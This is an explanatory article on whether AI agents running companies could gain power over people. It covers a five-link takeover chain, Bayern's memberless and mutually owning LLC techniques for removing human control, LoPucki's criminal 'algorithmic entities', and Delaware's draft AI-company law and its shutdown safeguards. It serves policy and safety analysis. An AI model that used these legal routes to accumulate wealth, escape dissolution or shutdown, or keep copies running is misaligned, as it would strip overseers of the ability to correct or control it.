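# Could AI systems that hold a company's legal rights come to run the economy and gain power over people?

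## What is the scenario, and what would have to be true for it to happen?

An AI-run company is a business in which AI agents make the management decisions. AI agents are systems that pursue a task over many steps, using tools such as email, software and payments. Since at least 2018, writers on AI risk have described how such companies could cause people to lose control of the economy and, later, of government. In this scenario, AI agents take over the running of firms, use the legal rights those firms already hold, accumulate wealth, gain influence over people, and end up with power that voters and courts can no longer take away. The idea reached a wide audience in June 2026, when Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed a legal category for companies that need no people in them, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari attacked the proposal in the Financial Times.

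### What a company is in law

A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties in its own name. Human beings are natural persons, and all other legal persons, including companies, are juristic persons. In *The Rights Monster*, a working paper against legal personhood for AI, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) note that Pope Innocent IV is traditionally credited with the idea of a *persona ficta*, or fictional person, for his 1250 commentary on church law. A monastery could hold certain rights, but because it had no soul, its rights differed in kind from a human being's. In *Should AIs be people too?*, Brakel (2026) dates the modern business version to 1602, when the Dutch East India Company gained the ability to own property, make contracts and go to court as a single entity.

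If two sisters form a company to run a bakery, the company owns the ovens, rents the shop and employs the staff. It can sue a mill that delivers spoiled flour, and a customer who falls ill can sue it. If one sister sells her stake and the other dies, the lease continues because the company is the tenant.

"Legal standing" here means the ability to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in one's own name. A company has this standing from the day it is formed, but US law does not currently recognise AI systems as legal persons, according to AI Frontiers' *It's too early to ban AI personhood*. So an AI agent trying to acquire a warehouse, whether on instructions or not, needs a legal person, such as a company, to buy it.

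Companies also have limited liability, which means the owners can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's debts. Suppose Ana puts $10,000 into a new company that flies delivery drones, and the company earns another $5,000. A drone then falls on a truck and does $200,000 of damage. A court awards the truck's owner the full amount, and the company pays the $15,000 it has and closes. Ana loses her $10,000, and the truck's owner or his insurer bears the remaining $185,000 of the damage. Without a company, Ana would have owed the full $200,000 and could have lost her house and savings.

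The shield doesn't cover a person's own wrongs. If Ana had carelessly steered the drone herself, she would be liable even if she had acted through a company. But if an AI agent was steering, there may be no human who committed a wrong. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank raises a second difficulty in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026): AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can split one activity among many of them, each holding very little for a victim to claim.

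### Who does what inside a company

Owners put in the money, take the profits and can usually replace the people in charge. They are called shareholders in a corporation and members in a limited liability company (LLC), a flexible US form governed mainly by a private contract. Directors oversee the business and appoint its managers, who run it from day to day, and employees do the work. Ana may well fill all of these roles in her company.

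An AI agent cannot own shares in a company today because it has no legal standing. But one company can own another, and an AI agent that runs the first can decide how that company votes its shares in the second. Many places also bar AI agents from serving as directors. Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, allows only natural persons on a corporation's board, though those directors can sign whatever an AI system drafts. An employment contract requires a legal person on each side, so an AI agent that does an employee's work does it as the company's equipment.

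Management is the easiest role for an AI agent to fill, since it consists mostly of decisions and instructions, which owners have always been free to delegate. An LLC does not even need a board. Rhee (2025), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, argues that if the law made AI a legal person, an AI could serve as a director, officer, partner, member or manager, whereas now it is the firm's property. Rhee thinks this would be desirable only if AI creates more value as a manager than as a tool. Formal titles matter less for the question of power than they seem to, because an AI agent runs any company whose human directors approve everything it proposes.

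### The five links

The path from there to a loss of human power has five steps, and each depends on a claim about the world that could turn out to be false.

1. AI agents manage firms. For this to hold, they have to be good enough at running a business, over months and years, that owners leave the decisions to them.
2. The firms' legal standing serves the AI's decisions. When an agent chooses to buy a building or sue a rival, the company becomes the owner or the plaintiff, and no human being steps in to stop it.
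3. Those firms gain economic share. They have to grow faster than companies that people run. Growing along with everybody else is not enough.
4. AI systems influence people, including voters, customers and officials, enough to change what they do.
5. Wealth and influence become power that people cannot take back. Legislatures, courts and regulators would have to be unable, or no longer willing, to tax, break up or dissolve the companies.

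The scenario could still happen if some of these links failed. The second link seems to be the main legal question, and most of the public argument is about it, but it has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, the company has no human owner at all, or the law recognises the AI itself as a person. In the weak form, an ordinary company has ordinary shareholders who have stopped overruling the software. Governments could forbid both versions of the strong form without affecting the weak one. The third and fourth links can partly substitute for each other. A rich company with unpersuasive AI can hire human lobbyists and advertisers, while a very persuasive AI system might gain influence without much money. The first and last links are both necessary. If AI agents do not make the decisions, any power the companies gain belongs to people. If governments can still dissolve the companies,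 the result is only a set of rich firms.

The scenario's probability depends heavily on which of the five links it needs. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each link has an even chance of holding and that the links are independent. All five then hold one time in 32, or about 3%. If either the third or the fourth is enough, the figure rises to ½ × ½ × ¾ × ½, or about 9%. If the second is also unnecessary, because human-owned companies serve the purpose just as well, it is about 19%. The real links are surely not independent, since money buys influence and influence wins contracts. One weak link is a reason to reject the whole scenario only if the scenario can't happen without it.

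This scenario differs from the more familiar picture of an AI takeover, in which a system defeats human resistance by hacking, weapons or some other sudden move. *AI, Strategic Misalignment, and Paths to Legal Autonomy*, a personal essay, describes the difference as one between hard and soft power, and holds that soft power is the greater risk. A sudden takeover requires an AI system, or a group acting together, that can overpower people and sets out to do so. AI systems could gain power through companies without that ability or intent. Thousands of separate agents could each pursue an ordinary profit target, taking lawful steps that shareholders welcome because they profit from them. Some researchers call the broader process gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government. Because the process is slow, there may be no moment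 at which anyone raises the alarm, but parliaments would also have years to change the law.

### Who has argued for it

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, described nearly the whole chain of events in an early paper, *Human Indignity* (Yampolskiy, 2018). The paper builds on the legal scholar Shawn Bayern's argument that anyone could put software in control of an LLC and then withdraw, leaving a company with no human member. Yampolskiy argues that the software could be given any goal, from a religion to a joke, and the company would then pursue it with a company's rights. He calls this a "selfish meme", after Richard Dawkins's selfish gene. A superintelligent system in charge could search the law for loopholes as hackers search code, bury opponents in lawsuits, and write contracts with traps that no human lawyer would spot. It could also set up a second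 company to do something illegal and then cease to exist. Such companies would also be cheap to copy. Yampolskiy quotes the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki, who observes that some jurisdictions will form an entity in an hour for seventy dollars, and that a court order against a copy in one country does not affect copies elsewhere.

The company would then have to build up wealth. *Could an artificial intelligence be considered a person under the law?* (2018), Yampolskiy's version for general readers, stresses that companies do not die, so heirs never divide their fortunes. In the academic paper he calculates that a million dollars, invested for 150 years at the past century's rate of return, would become $1.6 trillion. That implies growth of about 10% a year before inflation, and if prices rise by 3% a year, the sum would be worth roughly $19 billion in today's money. A company that earns the market's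 return also increases its share of total wealth only to the extent that other investors spend their returns. Long-term investment alone could therefore make a company rich, but to become dominant it would also need Yampolskiy's other mechanisms, predatory pricing and free automated labour, which he names without showing that they would succeed.

He relies on the US Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision for the step from wealth to power, and reads it as allowing companies to give politicians unlimited sums. This overstates the decision, which freed companies to spend independently on campaigns but left in place the federal ban on corporate donations to candidates. His larger point still holds, because independent spending can also decide whether a politician wins or loses. Politicians who owe their seats to AI-run companies could then expand those companies' rights, so the fifth link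 feeds back into the second.

Yampolskiy therefore argues for the second, third and fifth links, with most of his detail on the second, and assumes the first. He says the legal technique works even for a program that consists of a few "if" statements or decides at random, so controlling a company does not make a program competent. The rest of the scenario requires an AI system that can outdo human businesses and lawyers, and in 2018 he could only suppose one. For the fourth link, he offers little beyond bought politicians and fake online users. He also thought a legal ban on AI entities was unlikely because it would mean changing company law in many jurisdictions. Hoel and Aguirre report that at least four US states had prohibited AI personhood by 2026, but such a ban does not by itself stop a company, which is already a legal person, from acting on software's decisions. Yampolskiy conceded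 that successful attacks through the law would probably do less harm than a hostile superintelligence acting directly.

Josh Harlan's opinion piece for The Hill, *It's game over for people if AI gains legal personhood* (2025), argues that the real danger is AI systems quietly collecting legal rights to property, contracts and financial assets until they amount to an economic force that people cannot easily challenge. This could happen without a hostile machine, and Harlan contrasts it with the usual fear that AI will escape human control. His claim asserts the second, third and fifth links together. He illustrates it with a 2015 essay by the entrepreneur Peter Reinhardt, who divided workers into those above and those below the "API", the interface through which programs exchange instructions. Uber drivers are below it, because software sends them their jobs, steers them by changing prices,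 and can replace any of them at little cost.

The example is good evidence for the first link, since it shows software already doing part of a manager's job on a large scale. It is weaker evidence for Harlan's thesis about rights, because Uber's dispatch system owns no property and has signed no contracts. It directs drivers for a company owned by human shareholders, which suggests that the weak form of the second link may be enough.

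Harari's article appeared on 8 June 2026, days after Milei's own piece in the same newspaper. In the Italian version, *Se l’intelligenza artificiale guida le aziende*, Harari (2026) notes that companies under Milei's plan could have human shareholders but would not need them. La Nación's *Yuval Harari cuestionó a Milei por su iniciativa* (2026), which carries long passages of the article in Spanish, gives his core argument that legal personhood is an all-purpose key. A government may grant it so that AI agents can start businesses, and Harari concedes that they might create enormous wealth, but it also gives them access to the financial, economic and political systems. A company that can hold a bank account can presumably also sue and donate to a campaign.

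His second argument is about deterrence. He writes that a human chief executive fears bankruptcy as part of the company, but as a living creature fears ten years in prison much more. An AI chief executive would be only a part of the company. The threat of prison would not deter it, and it would presumably do anything to avoid bankruptcy, since that would be its end.

Milei saw a contradiction in this argument. In his official reply, Presidencia de la Nación's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026), he asked whether AIs care about punishment or not, because if bankruptcy is death to them, they have more to lose than any human manager and should keep well within the law. He is right about the period before the accident, when Ana's drone company has something to protect and a manager who cares only about its survival will be careful. Harari is right about what happens afterwards, when the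 company has $15,000 and owes $200,000. It then has nothing more to lose by trying an illegal scheme with one chance in twenty of bringing in $300,000. A human manager might still refuse for fear of prison, but Harari's executive would not. Both men assume that an AI manager would mind the company's death, which depends on how its developers trained it and what instructions it has.

Harari's example for the last step is the Dutch East India Company, which Milei had praised as the pioneer of limited liability that made Amsterdam rich. Harari replied that the company burned the port of Jayakarta in 1619, built Batavia in its place and ruled an Asian empire from there for the benefit of its shareholders. Historians call it a company-state. A country that gives AI legal personhood risks becoming an "AI state", whose people would find non-human companies even harder to rebel against than human-run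 ones.

Milei's best reply is to this analogy. He argues that the Dutch state had delegated to the company the powers to govern territory, use military force and make treaties, whereas a modern company answers to a government that can seize its assets or dissolve it. So the analogy shows what a company can do once it commands soldiers, but not whether wealth alone would ever let it command them. Harari argues for the second link and, by analogy, for the fifth. He mostly assumes that AI agents could run companies well and that those companies would grow large.

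The analogy also conflicts with his argument about prison. The Irish Times' *Argentina’s AI chief executives are a scary thought* (2026) notes that the same company slaughtered the people of the Banda Islands, who had resisted its demand that they trade with no one else. The people who ran that company had the biological fears that Harari counts on to restrain a chief executive.

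## Can software already control a company under existing law?

An AI agent can already run a company that people own, which is the weak form of the second link. The strong form requires a company with no human owner. Shawn Bayern, a Florida State University law professor whose work Yampolskiy built on, has argued since 2014 that American law allows one. In *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (Bayern, 2019), he argues that a robot can, for practical purposes, buy a house or file a lawsuit, because an LLC with no human member could do both on the software's instructions. He guesses that if a hundred lawyers were asked whether a robot can do these things, they would probably all say no. Bayern is probably right about at least one way of setting up such a company, although no court seems to have tested one.

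The idea began with Bitcoin. *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (Bayern, 2014) pointed out that whoever holds the right digital key can spend bitcoins, even if the holder is a program. Software running a network of vending machines could collect the takings and pay a stranger to restock them. But without legal standing, it could not own the machines or sue a dishonest supplier.

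### A company with no members

Suppose Ana, the owner of the drone company, wants to hand it over to its software permanently. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) sets out four steps for doing this.

1. Ana forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever the software determines.
3. She transfers the drones, the computers and any rights in the software to the company.
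4. She withdraws, and the company has no members left.

Forming the company and handing over the property are routine. Binding the company to software is less familiar, but contracts often depend on things that neither side decides. A lease, for example, can tie the rent to an inflation index. Bayern argues that an operating agreement can refer to a program's output in the same way, if a court could verify that output. The legal scholar Lauren Scholz has suggested that a contract deferring to an algorithm may be too vague to enforce. Bayern replies that courts enforce much vaguer contracts, and that Ana can make hers as exact as she needs.

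The program doesn't have to be intelligent, but it needs a way to hire a lawyer, because the company loses by default if somebody sues it and nobody responds. Ana could solve this before she leaves by putting a lawyer on retainer.

The main dispute is about her withdrawal, which leaves the company without a member. Under the Uniform Law Commission's LLC act, a model statute for states to adopt, a company must dissolve after 90 consecutive days without a member. New York allows 180 days, or any other period the operating agreement sets. Virginia sets no default deadline for replacing the last member.

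Bayern argues that the 90-day rule is only a default, which applies unless the operating agreement replaces it. The uniform act lists the dissolution rules that no agreement can override, such as a court's power to dissolve a company, and the 90-day rule is not on the list. On this reading, Ana could set the period at a thousand years in the operating agreement.

Even if a court disagreed, dissolution would only begin a winding-up period, in which the company settles its affairs and can still sue and be sued. This period can last years, and people who are not members can manage it, so Bayern thinks software could control even a dissolved company. That would be of limited use, since the company should be closing its business. Bayern, Burri and colleagues concede in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, which compares four countries' laws as of 2017, that software relying on such rules would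 indefinitely prolong what lawmakers meant to be temporary.

### Two companies that own each other

Ana can avoid the 90-day rule by forming two LLCs, A and B, and binding both to the software. She makes A a member of B and B a member of A, then withdraws from both. Each company still has one member, so neither has to dissolve. *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* describes this arrangement in a footnote (Bayern, 2016).

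The arrangement works because LLC statutes allow companies to be members and generally lack a restriction found in corporation statutes. A Delaware corporation's majority-owned subsidiary cannot vote the shares it holds in its parent, since the parent's directors could otherwise use those votes to keep themselves in office. Bayern argues that the arrangement would still work if a state copied that rule into its LLC statute, because A and B never need to vote when their operating agreements already leave every decision to the software.

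In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) doubts that the memberless company is lawful but accepts that the pair is. He concludes that people could probably set up such a pair in all, or nearly all, US jurisdictions. He wants governments to prevent such companies, so he had reason to look for a flaw.

Bayern also shows how a company could keep its human members but leave them powerless. An organiser could pay 1,000 strangers a small sum each to join an LLC, require 990 of them to approve any decision, and pay 20 of them to promise to vote no. With at most 980 votes available, no decision could pass, and the software would continue without interference. Four supporters of the project could get much the same result by requiring unanimous consent to interfere with the software and promising one another not to consent. A court can dissolve a deadlocked company if a member asks, but courts rarely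 do.

### Would a court allow it?

Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, argues that "an LLC ceases to be an LLC once it becomes memberless". New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation of one or more persons, and LLC statutes refer throughout to the members and managers who run the company. Scherer also reads New York's use of "him or her" for a manager as a sign that the legislature expected humans to be in charge.

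Bayern's 2019 essay is mostly a reply to Scherer. New York's definition of an LLC applies only where the context doesn't require otherwise, and the same statute provides for periods without members. The statute's pronouns prove little about what can manage a company, since companies have managed other companies in New York for decades. Several states also let people form an LLC before it has any members, so that a lawyer can keep it "on the shelf" for a future client.

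These examples refute the argument from definitions by showing that an LLC can exist without members, but they don't show that it can do so forever. A shelf company is expected to get its first owner, and a company whose only member has died is expected to get a new one. A judge who disliked Ana's thousand-year clause would therefore have a defensible reason to reject it. The same judge would find the pair harder to reject, because each company in it always has a member.

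Scherer also thinks that courts would refuse to accept such an absurd result, however the statutes are worded. Bayern asks how the question would reach a court. Suppose a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours find out that a robot controls the company, and they sue. It isn't clear what wrong they have suffered or what the judge should do. Dissolving the company might mean returning the house to a seller who has already been paid. An online business might have completed millions of transactions by then, and a court could hardly undo them. Bayern would have courts and legislatures address specific abuses rather than the company's lack of members.

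He has picked an easy case. If the company's drone had hit a truck, the truck's owner would have good reason to ask who was behind the company, and the judge would have an injured person to help. But the judge would probably want someone to pay that person, and ruling that the company had never validly existed would not necessarily identify anyone who had to.

Bayern adds that operating agreements are private documents, so an organiser could conceal the arrangement or name a false member. This is a good point about enforcement, but the ability to hide an arrangement is little evidence that the law permits it.

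No court appears to have ruled on a company that software controls without any human member. In 2017, Bayern and colleagues knew of no litigation over their British versions, and Bayern's reply to Scherer relies on statutes, hypothetical cases and rulings about ordinary companies. The nearest decisions concern blockchain organisations that never registered as companies. In one of them, *CFTC v. Ooki DAO*, a federal court in California let a regulator sue such an organisation as an unincorporated association. Its token holders were people, so the court did not have to decide how to treat an organisation with no human members.

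### Delaware's human directors

Removing the people from a corporation is harder than removing them from an LLC. Bayern thought a corporation with no humans in it was impossible because Delaware lets only natural persons be directors. LoPucki noticed that Delaware's statute puts a board in charge of a corporation "except as may be otherwise provided" in the statute or in the corporation's own certificate. He tested this by forming BA 230 Corporation, whose certificate provides that it has no board and that BA 230 LLC manages it instead. Delaware's Secretary of State accepted the filing.

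Registration doesn't prove that a court would uphold the arrangement, but other scholars read the provision the same way. If they are right, the rule about natural persons applies only to corporations with a board. The Model Business Corporation Act, on which many other states base their statutes, also lets shareholders agree to have no board.

A board may not be much of an obstacle to software control anyway. LoPucki describes an international trade in nominee directors, who lend their names for a fee and follow instructions. Newspaper research in 2012 found two people each listed as directors of more than 4,000 companies. In Delaware, whoever holds most of the voting shares can usually replace the directors at any time by signing a written consent. If the shareholder is an LLC that software controls, the software can replace any director who disobeys.

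This is much more difficult in companies listed on a stock exchange. Investors expect directors with reputations to lose, and US securities law requires anyone who controls more than 5% of the shares to disclose it. LoPucki concludes that software with no human controlling it could secretly control such a company only by committing securities fraud. Since many of the world's largest firms are listed, the techniques in this section are better suited to starting a company than to taking over a powerful one.

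### Why one permissive state may be enough

Ana needs only one state to accept her arrangement. Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the place where a company is formed governs its internal organisation wherever it does business. If Ana forms her LLC in Virginia and flies her drones in Texas, the company has to obey Texas's rules on safety and tax, but a Texas court would normally apply Virginia law to decide whether the company can exist without members. The US Supreme Court said in *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982) that the doctrine recognises that only one state should regulate a corporation's internal affairs, because otherwise several states could make conflicting demands of it.

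European law has moved in the same direction. In the 1999 *Centros* case, the European Court of Justice ruled that Denmark could not refuse to register the branch of a British company that did all its business in Denmark. The founders had incorporated in Britain to avoid Denmark's stricter rules on starting capital, which the court held they were entitled to do.

The doctrine has limits. A government can seize property within its borders, and a US state can refuse to let an outside company do local business as long as it doesn't interfere with interstate commerce. California and New York apply some of their own governance rules to companies from elsewhere. LoPucki thinks those rules would barely affect a company run by software, because they mostly concern relations among shareholders, directors and officers, who would be absent or taking instructions from the software. The doctrine also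 makes it harder for any single state to keep such companies out by banning AI personhood.

Other countries are stricter. LoPucki examined eight jurisdictions, including China, India, Japan and the Cayman Islands, and found that none allowed a company without members. But all eight let one company be a member of another, and the Cayman Islands did not require any human to take part in management.

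Bayern and colleagues look more closely at three European countries, including Germany. Lawyers there have argued since 1915 about the *Kein-Mann-GmbH*, a "no-man" limited company, which can arise when a company inherits its only owner's shares. Most accept that it can exist for a while but must then dissolve. One objection is that nobody would be left to make decisions, but Bayern and colleagues observe that software could now make them. However, Germany also requires directors to be natural persons, so the company would still need at least one human director.

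Switzerland requires a human in the governing body of every private company and forbids two companies from owning each other completely. A Swiss foundation has no members, but it needs at least three human trustees and is under permanent government supervision. A director of a Swiss company who leaves every decision to software may be liable for those decisions as if the director had made them. The shareholders could promise to cover that liability, and some people would presumably become directors on those terms.

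In the United Kingdom, every company must have at least one human director. A limited liability partnership doesn't need one, and its only members can be two companies. Those companies could agree that the partnership will do whatever a piece of software decides, and they wouldn't have to publish the agreement. If both companies then withdrew, no one could sign the annual accounts, and the registrar might eventually remove the partnership from the register. A creditor could also ask a court to wind it up. Bayern and colleagues therefore expect a partnership that keeps its two corporate members to last longer.

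### What the DAO statutes assume

Some legislatures have deliberately changed company law to accommodate software. Since 2018, Vermont's LLC law has included a type of LLC whose owners may provide for its governance "in whole or in part, through blockchain technology". Other places have legally recognized decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), whose rules run as programs on a blockchain and whose token holders usually vote on proposals. Wyoming included DAOs in its definition of an LLC in 2021, which drew criticism almost immediately, according to Kashin (2023). Tennessee and the Marshall Islands passed statutes in 2022 that also treat a DAO as a kind of LLC. More recently, Delaware and Argentina have drawn up proposals for companies managed by AI.

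Reyes (2021), in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood*, describes the state reforms as accommodating businesses "operated entirely through computer code". The DAO statutes are written for groups of members who use software to carry out their decisions, though Reyes's phrase could also describe Bayern's memberless company. Under Wyoming's act as passed, an algorithmically managed DAO could form only if someone could still update its programs. A DAO that approved no proposals and took no action for a year had to dissolve. Both rules make most sense if there are people to propose changes and vote on them.

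The statutes do less to ensure that those people exist. A blockchain identifies a token holder by a string of characters, so an AI agent with the right key can cast a vote as easily as a person can. The member would still legally have to be a person or a company, but the other members might not know that they were voting alongside software, or that it held a majority.

### Crime and the market for registrations

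LoPucki uses the term "algorithmic entity" for a company that software controls with no human participation, and he is certain that people will create them. A terrorist might want one to raise money. A dying millionaire might want one to pursue a cause too unpopular for any charity to support, and a business might hope to escape blame for what its software does. Others would create one out of curiosity, as some early computer virus writers did.

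LoPucki's main fear is crime. A program can already encrypt people's files and demand bitcoins to unlock them, but without a legal identity it can't easily lease an office or open a bank account with the proceeds. A false human identity is risky because people eventually expect to meet the human, whereas a company can send a different employee to every meeting without arousing suspicion. He argues that software would have its greatest advantage over human managers in illegal business, since the police cannot arrest it. One of his examples is a company that matches hired killers with customers and launders its fees through layers of other companies.

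There is good evidence that a company controlled by software could stay hidden. Researchers led by J.C. Sharman sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 company-formation firms in 181 countries. Almost half of the firms did not ask for proper identification, and 22% required no identity documents. In an earlier test, Sharman obtained a Nevada corporation with a nominee director and nominee shareholders, then opened an account for it at one of the five largest US banks. He supplied only a scan of his driving licence, which showed an old address.

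The evidence that software would turn to crime is much weaker. LoPucki infers that it would because software is hard to punish, but every motive he lists belongs to the human who launches the company and sets its goal. An honest founder's company would break the law only if its software found that crime served the goal and nothing in its training or instructions prevented it.

LoPucki and Bayern also disagree about whether legislatures could stop software from controlling companies. Bayern thinks they could easily amend their LLC statutes. LoPucki replies that governments compete to sell company registrations, so they don't add restrictions. Delaware got more than a quarter of its revenue from these sales in 2005. If it demanded proof of a human controller, founders who objected could register elsewhere and still do business in Delaware.

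The argument is persuasive about states acting alone, but Congress can legislate for all of them. LoPucki doubted that it would, citing an estimate that a bill requiring companies to disclose their human owners had a 1% chance of passing. Congress enacted such a law in 2021. In 2025, however, the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, which brought the result closer to what LoPucki expected.

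### How much difference does one human make?

Bayern also argues, in reply to people who find all this alarming, that a company with no humans gives software hardly any power that it could not get from "a single willing collaborator". Ana would be one if she stayed on as the only member and never looked at the accounts.

LoPucki answers that even the least scrupulous human would refuse to do some things, whereas software may be indifferent to the people it harms. A human can also go to prison, a point Harari also made eight years later. And because humans are hard to copy, someone who wants ten companies in ten countries has to find ten people to trust, or use one person for all ten and give a court grounds for treating the companies as one.

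These differences depend on the human paying attention. They mostly disappear if he is one of the nominees LoPucki describes, with thousands of directorships and no time to read what he signs. Such a nominee could in theory still go to prison, but prosecutors would have to prove that he knew what the company was doing.

Ana would be in a stronger position than a nominee. As the only member of an ordinary LLC, she could rewrite the operating agreement at any time, dismiss the software and keep the profits, which is why Bayern considers an arrangement fragile if it depends on a single remaining founder. But a careful drafter could take that power away too, because the uniform act allows an operating agreement to require an outsider's approval for any amendment. Ana could then remain the company's sole owner but be unable to change how it makes decisions.

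## Which governments propose companies managed by AI?

At least two governments have drafted laws for companies managed by AI. In late May 2026, President Milei sent Argentina's Congress a reform of company law that he says would allow companies with no people in them. Days later, officials in Delaware finished a draft bill for a new kind of company whose manager must be an AI agent.

Neither government proposes to make an AI system itself a legal person. If Ana's drone company replaced its AI manager with a rival product, the company would still own the drones and owe its suppliers, just as it would if a human manager resigned. If the AI system were the legal person, it would own the drones, and Ana would have no right to replace it.

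News reports often blur this difference. In *Delaware AIC*, Stan (2026) describes the state as offering AI agents "a legal identity of their own", but under the draft that identity belongs to the company. The draft counts an AI agent as a "person" where that word refers to a company's manager, but it doesn't let the agent own anything.

### Europe's electronic persons

The European Parliament once considered making machines legal persons. In a resolution of 16 February 2017, it asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to study ways of compensating people harmed by robots. The options included compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and, in the long run, giving the most sophisticated robots "the status of electronic persons responsible for making good any damage".

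A robot can pay for damage only if somebody has given it money or insured it. Personhood would therefore have helped victims little more than compulsory insurance alone could, and it might have given manufacturers an excuse not to pay. In April 2018, more than 150 specialists in AI, law and ethics opposed personhood for robots in an open letter. They argued that a robot could not have the legal status of a company because a company has people who represent and direct it. Bayern's memberless LLC challenges that premise, but few European lawmakers seem to have wanted to test it.

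The Commission never proposed electronic persons. An expert group advising it concluded in 2019 that liability law did not need them, since courts could hold existing people and companies responsible. The Parliament dropped the idea in October 2020, when it resolved that AI systems have "neither legal personality nor human conscience".

### Who could own a Delaware AI company?

Delaware's proposal began with a resolution asking the state's AI Commission to draft legislation for testing AI agents in corporate governance, according to Delaware News, the state government's news service. The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) reported that the Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, had formed a group to work out how the test might work. The resulting draft, the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create the "artificial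 intelligence company", or AIC. For now, AICs could operate only in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which officials can exempt participants from some rules.

An AIC has exactly one member, which can be a human or a Delaware company. But only companies and other organisations may apply to join the trial, so Ana would have to set up a company such as Ana Holdings LLC to be the member. An AIC that loses its member must dissolve, and one AIC cannot own another. These rules prevent Bayern's two main techniques, the memberless company and the pair of companies that own each other.

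They don't exclude an ordinary Delaware LLC controlled by software. If Ana Holdings had no human members, it could still meet the draft's definition of a member. The officials reviewing its application might well refuse it, but they would first have to notice that it had no human members. The draft makes applicants disclose the criminal and regulatory records of their key personnel and lets officials ask for any other information, but it doesn't expressly require applicants to name their beneficial owners, the humans who ultimately own or control them.

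The draft does require a human being in two roles. The application must name a contact for regulators, and a "member representative" acts for the member. Neither has to own part of the business or supervise the AI agent. One of LoPucki's nominees could probably fill both roles.

### What could the AI manager do?

The draft defines an AI agent as software that pursues "specific, predetermined goals without routine human supervision or intervention". As manager, the agent can do whatever the company's business requires within a written statement of purpose. That purpose can be anything lawful except banking. The agent can also decide when to pay profits to the member. It must keep a signed record of every action.

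A human can manage an AIC only temporarily. If the company loses its AI manager, the member must run the business until it appoints another agent, which it has to do within 30 days. If it doesn't, a court may dissolve the company.

The draft allows only the member to bring a lawsuit in the company's name to enforce its rights, so the agent's power to sue is narrower than the proposal's supporters suggest. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, write that an AIC could sue "at the agent's direction". John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the corporate lawyer who was the principal drafter, told Spotlight Delaware, a local news outlet, that agents could file lawsuits. The restriction would hinder the tactic Yampolskiy feared, in which an AI system overwhelms its opponents with lawsuits, unless the member approved every lawsuit the agent suggested.

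The member also has considerable power over the agent, since it can retrain the agent or dissolve the company whenever it likes. But the draft lists rules that an operating agreement cannot change, and the list includes a court's power to dissolve the company but not the member's. Ana Holdings could perhaps agree to give up its right to dissolve the company, much as Ana could lock herself out of decisions in an ordinary LLC.

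### The supervised trial

A committee with ten voting members would decide which companies take part in the programme. The members would include Delaware's Secretary of State, Attorney General and Supreme Court Chief Justice. The governor and the Secretary of State would appoint six of the ten. Each applicant would list the state laws and licensing rules it wants to be exempt from, and the agency that enforces a law or rule could veto an exemption from it. Criminal and consumer-protection laws would always apply. The programme would last 30 months, and each company would have up to 24 months to complete its test.

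Before doing business with anyone, an AIC must disclose that it is part of a temporary test and that Delaware does not endorse it, and must explain how to complain. The draft allows tests only with "counterparties", which it defines as entities, not individuals. Read literally, this would let Ana's AIC deliver parcels for a bakery company but not for a baker who had never formed a company. The drafters may not have intended this. The rule doesn't protect bystanders, such as the owner of the truck that Ana's drone hits.

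The Secretary of State could suspend a participant immediately and order its AIC to dissolve if she had reasonable grounds to believe it was breaking the law, exceeding its purpose or harming Delaware's residents. The participant could appeal to the committee, which she chairs, but the draft allows no further appeal. Applicants would also have to swear that they are technically able to shut down their agent.

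These legal powers to shut a company down are strong, but how well they work in practice depends partly on whether that oath is true. The draft doesn't require officials to test the shutdown before the company starts business. Copies of a company's software can also keep running elsewhere after the company loses its legal existence.

Many of the safeguards come from the rules for the trial rather than the rules for the AIC itself. According to Spotlight Delaware, Patibanda-Sanchez wants to make the AIC part of the state's permanent law if the trial goes well. The capital rules and the courts' power to dissolve an AIC are in the chapter that creates the company, so they could carry over unchanged. The committee's review of applicants, the disclosures to customers and the Secretary's emergency powers are in the chapter that creates the trial. Legislators would have to write these into the permanent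 law to keep them.

### Who pays when something goes wrong?

The member must give the AIC enough cash to start with and add more when necessary. To be "adequately capitalized", the AIC must be able to pay its debts as they fall due and have enough capital for its type of business. Its assets must also exceed its liabilities by a minimum amount that the Secretary of State sets, and it must hold at least that amount in cash or similar assets. Insurance is optional.

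If the AIC had adequate capital when it caused harm, the member is generally not liable for what the AI agent did. This protection does not apply if the member used the company for fraud or a willful violation of law, or should have known that the company was operating outside its stated purpose. The draft defines "willful" unusually broadly, to include a member who should have known that the conduct was of a prohibited kind.

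Suppose the minimum is $10,000 and Ana's AIC has $15,000 and no debts when its drone does $200,000 of damage to the truck. The company passes the numerical tests, but a court might still decide that $15,000 was too little for a drone business. Otherwise, the liability shield seems to protect Ana Holdings, and the truck's owner can collect only $15,000.

But another part of the draft requires the member to keep the company adequately capitalized and lets a creditor enforce that duty. Once the AIC owes $200,000, it needs more than $210,000 in assets to be adequately capitalized again. On a literal reading, the truck's owner could demand that Ana Holdings put in another $195,000, which would cover nearly all the damage that the shield was supposed to protect Ana Holdings from paying for. A court would have to reconcile the two provisions, and the draft offers little guidance on how.

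Even under the reading that favours him, the truck's owner could collect only if Ana Holdings had money. Applicants must prove that they are adequately capitalized themselves, but the holding company would normally protect Ana's own savings from his claim.

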